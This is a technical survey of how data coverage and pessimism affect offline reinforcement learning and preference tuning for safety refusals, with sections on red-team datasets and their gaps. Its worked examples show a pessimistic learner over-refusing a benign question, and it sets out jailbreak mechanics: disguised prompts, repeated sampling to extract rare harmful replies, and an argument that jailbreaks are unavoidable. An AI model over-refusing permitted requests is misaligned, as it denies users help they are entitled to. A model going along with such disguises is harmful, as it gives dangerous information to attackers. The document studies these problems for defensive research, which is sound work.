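In 2022 Kumar and colleagues tested their prediction about noisy data on a simulated robot arm, using equal amounts of noisy and expert data. The noisy data included failed attempts by an imperfect scripted controller. The success rates, in percent, were:

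| Task | Cloning, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Open, grasp | 33.2 | 51.9 | 92.4 |

The middle column separates the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the data. On the first task, switching from cloning to CQL on the same expert data gained 9 points, and then training CQL on noisy data instead gained another 62. CQL trained on noisy data also beat cloning trained on expert data across seven Atari games, which can last 27,000 steps.

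Cloning was also competitive in several other tasks. Using human demonstrations for a simulated robotic hand, cloning opened a door 86.3 percent of the time, compared with 79.1 percent for tuned CQL. The two were nearly equal at manipulating a pen, and both failed completely at relocating an object. In a large maze, cloning succeeded 4.8 percent of the time and CQL never did. In small gridworlds, cloning was the best method when the data came from a perfect expert and the starting positions stayed the same, but the reinforcement learning methods did much better when the starting positions changed.

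The comparison between CQL and cloning depends heavily on tuning. Untuned CQL had a higher average than cloning in only one of eleven combinations of task and expert data, and by less than the margin of error. Kumar and colleagues tuned CQL by checking its value estimates for signs of overfitting or underfitting, without running the policy. In a medium-sized maze, this raised its success rate from 20.8 to 55.9 percent, about level with cloning's 53.2. They gave cloning an advantage by reporting its best checkpoint, so the gains from tuning are real, but achieving them takes more skill than cloning requires.

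*Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026), a later study of pooled data from different robots, also finds that rewards are most useful when much of the data is poor. It attributes this advantage to methods that give less weight to bad actions but still learn from the useful parts of flawed attempts.

### Coverage near the states a good policy visits

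If an offline policy performs badly, it may have learned the wrong actions for the states in its data, or it may have reached states that the data do not contain. Park, Frans and colleagues separated these explanations in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024). They trained policies offline on six tasks, then continued training them on new interaction data. Throughout, they measured how far each policy's actions were from a near-optimal expert's on three sets of states: the training states, held-out states from the same dataset, and the states the policy reached when it ran.

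In many tasks, only the error on the last set fell during the extra training, and that error was the best predictor of the policy's reward. The policies had apparently learned nearly all they could for familiar states, and their failures came from unfamiliar ones.

Park and colleagues then compared coverage with quality directly by adding increasing amounts of noise to an expert's actions in two tasks, navigating a large maze and manipulating a pen. Performance generally improved as the noise widened coverage, even though the recorded actions became worse. They advise practitioners to put coverage ahead of optimality, "particularly around the states that the optimal policy will likely visit". Adding noise produces this kind of coverage because the expert strays a little from a good path but keeps heading for the goal. Two tasks are a small basis for general advice, which also assumes that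 the data include rewards.

The way a learner uses those rewards also affects how much it gains from coverage. One common method clones every action in the data but gives more weight to those with higher estimated values. Another trains the learner to choose actions with high estimated values and penalizes it for moving away from the data. Park and colleagues found that the second method did as well or better in 15 of 16 settings. Weighted cloning still raises the probability of bad actions, though by less than good ones, and with limited data it can end up copying nearly every action in the data. Weighting refusals by a quality score during SFT is similar and may have the same weakness.

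### When random data were enough

The most extreme result in favor of coverage comes from factory scheduling. In a job shop problem, each job is a series of operations that machines must carry out in order, and the goal is to finish the last job as early as possible. Van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, trained a pessimistic offline method called CDQAC on a flexible version of the problem, in which several machines can sometimes perform the same operation. One dataset came from simple dispatching rules, such as choosing the job with the most work remaining, and another from a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of schedules over many generations. A third combined the two, and a fourth came from choosing at random among the feasible options at each step.

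The last two columns below give the average percentage by which the finished schedules exceeded the best known completion time, so lower is better. SACo is measured relative to the dispatching rules.

| Training data | SACo | TQ | CDQAC | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 1.0 | 0.58 | 12.3 | 29.1 |
| Genetic algorithm | 3.0 | 0.89 | 13.1 | 13.9 |
| Rules and genetic algorithm | 4.0 | 0.81 | 11.3 | 22.4 |
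| Random | 7.7 | 0.58 | 10.7 | 21.9 |

CDQAC did best on random data and worst on the high-quality schedules from the genetic algorithm. Cloning did best on those schedules by a wide margin. Adding the rule-based schedules to the genetic algorithm's schedules improved CDQAC but made cloning much worse.

The policy trained on random data also greatly outperformed the schedules it learned from, the best of which took 28.2 percent longer than the best known time. A schedule that is poor overall can still contain good stretches, and a learner that uses rewards can combine a good beginning from one schedule with a good ending from another.

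Across eight datasets, including some that mixed random choices into the dispatching rules, coverage correlated strongly with CDQAC's error (−0.946), while quality had no significant correlation with it. However, the datasets also differed in size, which weakens this evidence. The rules supplied 16 schedules per problem, the random policy 100 and the genetic algorithm 200. The lead of random data over the combined set was also small compared with the variation between training runs, and it disappeared when the policy could draw 100 schedules and keep the best. The experiment shows that random data were sufficient, but not that they were better than a varied set of good schedules. Not every method that used rewards benefited from random data. Implicit Q-learning, which never estimates the value of actions outside the data, did worst on random data.

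Van Remmerden and colleagues give two conditions for their result. First, the reward at each step has to match the final objective. It does here because each reward is the delay that the step adds to the schedule. Second, good and bad policies have to produce sequences of equal length. A random scheduler always completes its schedule, so its data include late decisions, while a random Atari player usually loses early and never sees the later stages.

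They tested the conditions on small problems, where the four datasets had initially given almost equal results. When each schedule had a 10 percent chance of being cut off at every step, the error with random data rose from 11.6 to 39.1 percent, compared with 27.4 percent for the dispatching rules. When they replaced every negative reward with −1, which hides how bad a delay was, the error was 20.5 percent with random data and 17.6 percent with the genetic algorithm's data. Giving the reward only at the end raised the error less, but the increase was again largest with random data.

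CDQAC came close to its full performance with only about 10 of the original 500 training problems, even on benchmark problems from other sources. This resembles training a language model on many different responses to a few prompts. But the scheduling problems all follow the same rules, whereas learning to refuse a request for malware may do little to help a model with a question about medication.

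### Variety without rewards

Robot imitation learning resembles SFT on refusals more closely, because the robot copies demonstrations without rewards to indicate which ones are good. Recent studies suggest that the value of diverse demonstrations depends on which aspects of them differ.

*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that covering more tasks improved transfer more than collecting more demonstrations of each task. Differences between demonstrators could hurt performance, partly because people moved at different speeds, and correcting for speed improved it substantially. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the shape of the movements while keeping the number of demonstrations at 100. Some variety helped, but too much made it unclear which movement was right. The better a robot had mastered the task, the less variety it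 could tolerate.

Variety between people is not always harmful, though. In *EgoVerse* (2026), a study of human demonstrations recorded from the wearer's viewpoint, adding demonstrators steadily reduced prediction error on folding clothes, even though the total amount of data stayed at eight hours. The study measured error in predicted movements, not success at folding, so the result may not carry over to a working robot.

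For refusal data, these results suggest collecting varied requests rather than many conflicting styles of answer to the same request. Annotators who disagree about whether to refuse a question create the same kind of ambiguity as demonstrators who take different routes.

### Differences from language models

In these control tasks, a program can check whether a robot grasped an object or calculate the length of a schedule, but whether a model should refuse an ambiguous medical question is a matter of judgment. A reward model or a judge can score the model's responses, but the scores only approximate what the developer wants. In the scheduling experiment, replacing exact rewards with cruder ones hurt training on random data more than training on the genetic algorithm's data. The cloning results apply most directly to SFT on refusals, and cloning depended on good demonstrations.

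The state spaces in these tasks are also small enough to count. Santos and colleagues could include every state-action pair, which is impossible for prompts and replies. SACo, which is based on the number of distinct state-action pairs, would be almost useless for text, because any two sets of prompt-reply pairs of the same size, without duplicates, would score about the same. To measure coverage, a developer must first sort requests into kinds, and the result depends on how finely the kinds are divided.

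Finally, most of these policies learned only from the dataset. A pretrained language model may recognize a request about weapons in a language missing from its safety data, but it may also have a strong tendency to answer such requests. Gaps in coverage can therefore do more or less damage than in the control experiments, depending on what the model already does.

Pretrained models still need good demonstrations. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), which describes further training of the pretrained robot model π0.5, gives the example of an operator who closes a gripper after looking at a side view that the cameras did not record. In the data, the gripper closes for no visible reason, so the model cannot learn when to close it. A refusal has the same flaw if the annotator based it on earlier messages that the training prompt leaves out.

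## Coverage results for language models trained on preferences

Unlike refusals collected for SFT, preference pairs carry some information about rewards, so several theorists have applied coverage and pessimism to preference tuning. Their theorems mostly concern response coverage, and most of their experiments use summarization and general chat, so applying these results to safety data requires further argument.

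### Why DPO needs broader coverage than online training

Song and colleagues compared DPO with online reinforcement learning when both start from the same preference pairs. Both methods aim to maximize expected reward minus a KL penalty, and earlier researchers had described them as equivalent in theory.

The policy that best meets this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is why DPO can use $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as an implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt. It fits the implicit reward to the pairs by minimizing

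$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This loss depends only on replies that appear in the preference pairs. It determines how probable those replies should be relative to each other, but not how much probability they should have in total.

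Suppose a model has three possible replies to a request for bomb-making instructions: a refusal with reasons, a curt refusal, and the instructions. The reference model gives the instructions once in a thousand replies and otherwise chooses equally between the refusals. A developer samples 300 pairs, and there is a 55 percent chance that none of the 600 replies contains the instructions. If annotators prefer the refusal with reasons 73 percent of the time and β is 1, the loss is lowest for any policy that makes this refusal 2.72 times as likely as the curt one. Two very different policies do so:

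| | Reference | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with reasons | 49.95% | 73.0% | 7.3% |
| Curt refusal | 49.95% | 26.9% | 2.7% |
| Bomb-making instructions | 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| KL divergence from reference | 0 | 0.11 | 5.90 |

The loss neither pushes the model toward Policy 2 nor keeps it away, so how the model generalizes determines whether probability moves to better or worse responses outside the training data. In a simulation with 500 possible responses, Song and colleagues used DPO to train a model on preferences among half of them, treating each response as unrelated to the others. The average probability of the other half rose during training, although some of those responses were very bad. In another simulation, where 100 responses shared 16 features, DPO lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data but correctly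 raised the probability of the best response, which the data did not contain.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO is safe from this problem under global coverage, which requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}\quad\text{for every policy, prompt and response.}$$

Global coverage requires the reference model to give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$, because a policy may put all its probability on one response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ possible replies of 100 tokens, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{500}$. DPO's shortfall is at most on the order of $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference model's own responses. A language model gives every reply some probability, so global coverage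 technically holds, but $C_{\text{glo}}$ is so large that the bound is useless. If the reference model gives some response no probability, a DPO policy can have a very small ε and still score minus infinity on the objective, because its KL penalty is infinite. Policy 2 approaches this case as the reference probability of the instructions falls to zero.

Online training needs less coverage because it applies the KL penalty to replies that the current policy writes. Under Policy 2, nine in ten of those replies would be bomb-making instructions, and the penalty would be heavy. The proof has three steps:

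1. Suppose the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$. The reference policy earns at least $-R$ and pays no penalty. The trained policy maximizes the objective, so it must do at least as well, and its reward cannot exceed $R$. Its KL divergence is therefore at most $2R/\beta$.
2. The data then have to cover only policies within this distance of the reference model. Let $C_{\text{KL}}$ be the largest probability ratio that any of them reaches.
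3. The shortfall is at most on the order of $C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where ε is now the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses.

$C_{\text{KL}}$ never exceeds $C_{\text{glo}}$ and may be far smaller. But it can still be very large, because a limit on KL divergence only weakly limits how much probability a policy gives to replies that are rare under the reference model. A policy can stay within a KL divergence of 1 and give 5 percent of its probability to a reply that the reference model would write once in ten billion attempts. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a β of 0.1, the limit on KL divergence in the first step is 20. Song and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conjecture that KL-penalized training can fail even when the data cover the best policy well.

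The proof also suggests a way to improve DPO without more labeled data. Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabeled replies from the model. In summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 44.4 to 50.5 percent and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. It still did worse than full online training, so the KL penalty does not explain the whole difference between DPO and online training.

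### Building pessimism into preference tuning

How well an online method works depends on its reward model. Suppose the reward model in the bomb-making example gives 1 to the refusal with reasons, 0 to the curt refusal and, by mistake, 2 to the instructions. With a KL penalty, the best policy under these scores writes the instructions 0.4 percent of the time when β is 1 and 98 percent of the time when β is 0.1.

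Zhu and colleagues (2023) dealt with such errors by estimating rewards pessimistically. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, estimated the weights from comparisons, and scored each policy by the lowest reward that plausible weights would give it. If every pair in the data differs only in whether the refusal gives reasons, the comparisons do not determine the weight on "contains instructions". A pessimistic score then discourages any change in how often the model gives instructions. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) recount in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that Zhu and colleagues proved that their method needs good coverage only of the policy it is compared with, while DPO and the standard online method need coverage of all policies. The proof holds for policies built from a fixed set of features, so it does not apply directly to large language models.

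Huang and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee for general policies by changing one line of DPO. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), replaces the logarithm of the ratio $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with $z+\log z$, and limits how large the resulting reward differences can get. The added $z$ penalizes the policy according to

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

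which equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence from the reference model. The coefficient C* takes the largest ratio, whereas $C^{\pi}$ averages the ratios over the policy's own replies. The policy that gives 5 percent of its probability to a one-in-ten-billion reply has a KL divergence below 1 but a $C^{\pi}$ of about 25 million.

With the same mistaken rewards, the best policies under the two penalties give the instructions at these rates:

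| β | KL penalty | KL and chi-squared penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 1.0% |

The chi-squared penalty acts as pessimism because it tracks how far the reward model can be trusted. If the reward model's typical error on the reference model's replies is $e$, its average error on the replies of a policy $\pi$ is at most about $e\sqrt{C^{\pi}}$. For any positive β,

$$e\sqrt{C^{\pi}}\ \le\ \beta C^{\pi}+\frac{e^2}{4\beta},$$

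so subtracting $\beta C^{\pi}$ makes up for the possible overestimate, except for a remainder that does not depend on the policy. The χPO policy's shortfall in expected reward, compared with any policy $\pi'$, is then at most on the order of

$$e\sqrt{C^{\pi'}}+\beta C^{\pi'}+\frac{e^2}{\beta}.$$

Since $e^2$ is proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of pairs, the shortfall under the best choice of β falls as $\sqrt{C^{\pi'}/n}$. Like Jiang and Xie's bound for pessimistic learners, this single-policy guarantee requires good coverage only of the policy chosen for comparison. For the same shortfall, a policy with a $C^{\pi'}$ of 8 requires four times as many pairs as one with a $C^{\pi'}$ of 2.

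The guarantee has several limits. The best β depends on $C^{\pi'}$, which the developer does not know, so in practice the bound grows with $C^{\pi'}$ instead of its square root. The bound also contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, where rewards now run from 0 to $R$. If $R$ is 5, the factor is about 22,000. Large reward gaps are likely in safety data. For example, annotators will almost always prefer a refusal to working bomb-making instructions. Such comparisons show which reply is better but give little information about how much better it is. The guarantee also assumes that people's preferences come from one hidden reward. Huang and colleagues prove that without this assumption, no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee, however much data it gets.

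Huang and colleagues show that adding an SFT loss to DPO can fail for general policies. Other theorists have proposed this addition as a form of pessimism, and it seems an easier way to keep a model close to good replies. In the counterexample from Huang and colleagues, a good reply and a bad one are both so rare that the data may contain neither, and the reward model may confuse them. No value of β makes DPO, with or without the SFT loss, perform comparably to χPO.

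They also tested χPO on summarization with a one-billion-parameter model. A judge compared the summaries with a baseline, and the win rates, in percent, were:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual settings (top row), the difference is within the margin of error. Pessimism helps when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak. A developer who tunes DPO carefully may gain little from pessimism, at least on summarization.

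### What pretraining and fresh samples contribute

All these bounds depend on how often the reference model writes good replies, which in turn depends on its earlier training. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study how pretraining produces this coverage. For a model $\hat\pi$ and a target policy $\pi$, they define the coverage profile

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

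the share of the target's replies that the model writes at least $N$ times too rarely. Replies with a ratio of 500, for example, count as missing when $N$ is 100 but not when it is 1,000. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a developer draws about $N$ replies and keeps the best.

The paper's main theorem concerns models that maximize the likelihood of their training text, as pretraining and SFT do. Coverage improves with more data at a rate that need not depend on the length of the text, whereas the KL divergence from the data can grow in proportion to length. The two measures also differ in how much rare events affect them. Suppose a kind of reply makes up one in 10,000 examples and a sample of 5,000 contains none. A simple frequency count then gives that kind of reply a probability of zero, which makes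 the KL divergence infinite even though only 0.01 percent of the target's replies are missing.

A low training loss does not guarantee good coverage. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence fell steadily while coverage sometimes got worse. The same could happen in SFT on refusals. A model trained on thousands of copies of one stock refusal may have a very low loss on refusals but almost never write a helpful one, which leaves preference tuning with few good replies to compare.

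The theorem also assumes that the training text contains suitable replies to the task. Pretraining text contains many explanations and some refusals, but probably few replies that decline the dangerous part of a request and help with the rest. It also contains harmful material, so the process that gives a model coverage of good replies also gives it coverage of harmful ones.

A developer can also improve coverage during preference tuning by collecting new replies from the model as it changes. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyze a simple version of this in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In each round, the current model writes pairs of replies, an annotator marks the better one in each pair, and DPO updates the model. A somewhat better model writes good replies more often, so the next batch contains more information about them.

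Let $C$ be a feature-based measure of how poorly the initial model can cover the target, $R$ the initial distance from the target in the model's parameters, and $\epsilon$ the distance the developer wants to reach. Leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors, the required numbers of pairs are

$$\text{offline: } \frac{C}{\epsilon^2}\qquad\qquad \text{on-policy: } \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\ C\ln\frac{R}{\epsilon}\right).$$

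With a $C$ of 10,000 and an $R$ of 5, the formulas give:

| Target distance $\epsilon$ | Offline | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 39,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 250,000 |

Poor coverage multiplies the total number of preference pairs that offline training needs, but with fresh samples it mainly affects the early rounds. Under a slightly stronger assumption, Kim and colleagues find that a developer should use large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters. With or without fresh samples, training needs at least about $C$ pairs before it makes reliable progress. If a model almost never writes a good partial refusal, the developer has to write some or prompt the model to produce them.

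In an experiment on general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three passes of offline DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 32.0 to 41.3 percent. Three rounds of on-policy DPO reached 45.4 percent. The proof assumes that annotators label pairs exactly by the true preferences. If a grader systematically favors refusals, the model will learn that preference, and it will do so faster with fresh samples.

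### When attackers choose the prompts

In all of these theorems, test prompts come from the same distribution as training prompts, so the probability of the prompt cancels out and the coverage ratios contain only the probabilities of replies given a prompt. Assuming the same distribution is reasonable for summarization, where next month's articles will resemble last month's. It is less reasonable for safety training, because attackers look for prompts on which the training failed.

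Let $\rho(x)$ be the probability of a prompt in the training distribution and $q(x)$ its probability under an attacker's strategy. The full ratio between the situations met in use and those in the data is

$$\frac{q(x)}{\rho(x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Suppose one in 10,000 training prompts uses some disguise, and the model complies with every harmful request that uses it and refuses all other harmful requests. Its failure rate is 0.01 percent on the training distribution and 100 percent against someone who always uses the disguise. The first factor in the ratio is 10,000. If the disguise never occurs in the training distribution, the factor is infinite and the theorems give no guarantee, although the model may still generalize correctly.

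Better response coverage does not fix this. On-policy training and HyPO collect new replies to the old prompts, and χPO penalizes unusual replies regardless of how unusual the prompt is. Kim and colleagues come closest to an exception with a variant that draws half its data from a designed distribution over both prompts and replies. The design spreads the data across all the features in the model, which removes the dependence on the initial coverage and lets training finish in two rounds. But it requires a known list of features and a separate calculation for every possible prompt, and the final error is still measured over the original prompt distribution.

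Attackers can also exploit rare replies through best-of-$N$ sampling, which developers use too. If a model gives harmful instructions in one of every 1,000 replies to a certain prompt, someone who sends that prompt 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting them at least once.

### Pessimism can favor refusing or complying

A language model can refuse any request, and a refusal almost never provides dangerous information, so a learner that is pessimistic about harm tends to favor refusal. Most reinforcement learning tasks have no comparable action that is safe in every situation.

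In a hypothetical example, a user asks a benign question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Refusing scores 1 for avoiding harm and 0 for helpfulness, with no uncertainty. Answering scores an estimated 0.98 for avoiding harm and 0.60 for helpfulness, with a margin of uncertainty that depends on how many similar questions the data contain.

| What the reward counts | Margin | Lower bound for answering | Score for refusing | Choice |
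|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 0.10 | 0.88 | 1.00 | Refuse |
| Harm and helpfulness | 0.10 | 1.48 | 1.00 | Answer |
| Harm and helpfulness | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.00 | Refuse |

If the reward counts only harm, the learner refuses even without a margin. If the reward also counts helpfulness, the learner stops refusing familiar questions, but it still refuses in the last row because it has seen too few similar questions. It needs benign examples on the same subject, which narrow the margin. More harmful prompts would not help.

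The example assumes the learner is certain about the value of refusing. χPO is pessimistic in a different way, because it penalizes distance from the reference model whatever that model does. Suppose the reference model refuses requests for malware once in 1,000 replies. A policy that always refuses them, choosing among refusals as the reference model does, has a $C^{\pi}$ of 1,000. χPO will then start refusing only if there is strong evidence for it. If the reference model already refuses 90 percent of questions about cleaning products, a policy that always answers them has a $C^{\pi}$ of 10, and the penalty favors over-refusal. Pessimism about rewards therefore can't replace a good reference model, and using it to prevent harm makes sense only if the reference model is already fairly safe.

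In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) object to the usual KL penalty for a similar reason. The penalty keeps a model from refusing everything, but for harmful prompts it also ties the model to a reference model that may comply. For those prompts only, they gave the reference model a prefix asking for an ethical response, while the trained model received the original request. With DPO, this change lowered the average attack success rate from 42.0 to 37.0 percent on the HarmBench benchmark and from 28.4 to 20.9 percent on 100 prompts from AdvBench. Adding the prefix to benign prompts as well made safety worse.

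The MT-Bench score, a general measure of helpfulness, fell slightly from 6.8 to 6.6, but it does not measure how often a model refuses benign prompts that sound harmful. The result supports the view that the choice of reference matters, though more than a third of the HarmBench attacks still succeeded.

### The argument that jailbreaks are unavoidable

Su and colleagues also argue that preference tuning cannot prevent jailbreaks. They divide each prompt into a concept, such as "how to build a bomb", and a query, which is the wording around it. An attacker may change the query but not the concept. Their argument rests on three main assumptions:

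- The concept alone determines which explanations are possible responses, and the query affects only their probabilities.
- Safety training leaves the harmful explanations possible, even if it makes them very improbable, and the model produces few irrelevant ones.
- By changing the query, an attacker can move the model's distribution over explanations by a distance of up to ε toward the harmful ones.

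The researchers count an attack as successful if harmful explanations together reach a probability of at least $p$. They treat each possible distribution over the $n$ explanations as a point in a geometric space. Some points are harmful already, others are within ε of a harmful point, and the rest are out of the attacker's reach. For a model drawn from the distribution that training produces, a jailbreak exists with probability at least

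$$1-\gamma_s\left(1-\Phi(a_\varepsilon)\right),\qquad a_\varepsilon\approx\frac{|E_h|-1-(n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)\,p\,(1-p)}}+\varepsilon\sqrt{n-1},$$

where $|E_h|$ is the number of harmful explanations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term $1-\Phi(a_\varepsilon)$ approximates the share of the space that is out of reach. The factor $\gamma_s$ is the highest density of trained models in that region, relative to an even spread over the whole space. Their product is an upper limit on the probability that training puts a model out of reach.

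With 1,000 explanations, half of them harmful, and a $p$ of 0.1, the out-of-reach share is below $10^{-300}$ even when ε is zero. Su and colleagues conclude that the safe region is too small for alignment to be realistic, and that developers need many safe explanations to offset the harmful ones. This favors coverage over quality, but the formula only counts explanations, so a hundred paraphrases of one refusal count as much as a hundred carefully reasoned replies.

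The small volume of the safe region is weak evidence, however, because training does not pick models evenly from the space. Suppose training always produces models that answer bomb-making requests with one particular refusal at least 99 percent of the time, but is otherwise unselective. These models fill only $0.01^{999}$ of the space, so their density is $10^{1998}$ times that of an even spread. The lower bound on the probability of a jailbreak is then far below zero, so the theorem rules out nothing. Su and colleagues state that their result applies only when training does not concentrate models in an extremely safe region, but whether training can do so is the question the theorem was supposed to settle.

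Changing the other assumptions would also weaken the conclusion. Removing dangerous material from the pretraining data could reduce the number of harmful explanations. The theorem also does not consider a separate filter, which could block a harmful explanation after the model writes it. Su and colleagues acknowledge that harm can depend on context and that their framework may not fully cover multi-turn conversations, which could make attacks easier or harder.

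Their theorem also takes ε as given and doesn't estimate how far real rewording can move a model. Training on many disguised versions of the same harmful request might reduce that distance, but the benefit would depend on whether the disguises resemble the ones attackers use.

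## Which harmful requests red-team data include and miss

Many harmful prompts in safety data come from red-teaming, in which people or models write prompts to elicit harmful output. The red team can leave out harmful requests when it decides what counts as harm, when it writes the prompts, and when it filters, labels and reuses them.

### From a list of harms to a dataset

Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, automated nearly the whole process. They started with 14 categories of harm from Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. For each category, an "uncensored" language model invented scenarios, then people who might appear in them, and then harmful requests those people might make. Wu and colleagues kept a request if Llama Guard marked it unsafe and its wording differed enough from the requests already in the set. GPT-4o mini wrote a safe reply to each one,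 which gave 26,311 examples. For a second set of 18,773, they disguised the requests with six published jailbreak methods and used a disguised version only if it got past the safeguards of Llama-3.1-8B.

Red-team datasets rarely include prompts about a harm that was missing from the initial list of harms. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, notes that many such lists start from regulations or theory and may miss failures that occur in deployed systems. Coverage of the listed harms can also be uneven. When Wu and colleagues used Llama Guard to classify the prompts in six earlier red-team datasets, most fell under violent crime, nonviolent crime or sexual content.

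Coverage also depends on which model writes the prompts. *AutoRed* (2025) reports that 4,512 prompts from Mistral-7B-Instruct passed its quality filter and none from Llama-3-8B-Instruct did, probably because the Llama model has stronger safety training. A model that refuses some subjects more than others would leave gaps in those subjects. Prompts can also be unrealistic in style. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used prompt sets, overuse openly alarming language that real bad actors rarely use.

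A filter's mistakes affect which requests remain in the dataset. If Llama Guard mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, the request drops out, although a model may need training on that kind of request. Keeping only the disguises that worked on one model can also leave out disguises that would work on another. A prompt that passes these filters can still drop out if no model writes an acceptable refusal to it, as López-Ávila and colleagues found with their political prompts.

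### How reuse passes on old categories

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or use red-team datasets. They found 107 eligible people through the dataset site Hugging Face and the research site Papers with Code, and invited 76, starting with those whose work had the most downloads, GitHub stars and citations. Twelve participants had created datasets and ten had reused existing ones. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and two researchers coded the transcripts by theme. Fifteen participants were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the study describes public research data better than the private data of large developers.

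Two participants took harmful instructions from AdvBench, and another took questions from BeaverTails, which has 14 categories of harm. Their work could therefore include only harms that the datasets' creators had thought of. Participants seldom questioned the inherited categories, though they sometimes narrowed them. One chose mostly requests about illegal acts because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious.

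The number of prompts in a reused set can also overstate its variety. One participant said that BeaverTails lists more than 100 harmful actions but that most of its sentences reword the same ones. Another found AdvBench repetitive in its risks and phrasing.

Some participants found labeling errors. In the one case that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe in detail, a participant removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because the labels did not match his understanding of copyright violation. This may be more a disagreement about the law than a mistake. He and another participant were unsure whether a model does harm by supplying the lyrics of a popular song. A third, who was working abroad, could not decide whether questions about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between the two countries.

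People who write a dataset from scratch avoid inherited categories but still rely on personal judgment. One team collecting social stigmas kept those that looked reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. Another participant read real users' jailbreak attempts and then sorted them into six kinds. This approach can reveal harms that nobody had listed. Even then, a participant who ran jailbreaking competitions said, "You can never say this is representative", because new attacks keep appearing.

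### Languages, conversations, specialist harms and tools

A dataset that covers many languages may cover some of them badly. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined 20 datasets one language at a time, for a total of 25 portions in Hausa, Swahili and French. They checked whether each kind of harm had any native material, meaning text that people originally wrote in that language:

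| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted translation | Native |
| Extremism | None | Native, partial | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Adapted translation | Native |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated | Native | Translated |

Hausa and Swahili have no native material on self-harm or sexual content. This is a serious gap because people often discuss these subjects through idiom and euphemism that a translation from English will not contain. Swahili does have native data on misinformation, because researchers collected Swahili posts around an election, but French has none, so a shortage of resources does not explain the whole pattern.

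Reuse makes the Swahili data look more plentiful than they are. One dataset of 101,014 items merges three older collections, and tweets from the same pool appear in four of the audited datasets. For Hausa, the problem is more often access. The paper on one benchmark describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the released files contain 300.

The labels are also hard to check, because only six of the 25 portions include a measure of how well annotators agreed in that language. The lowest value, for a set of Swahili passages from Kenya, was 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators were local fact-checkers, so Onuoha and colleagues suspect that the categories, which came from a comparison of several countries, did not fit.

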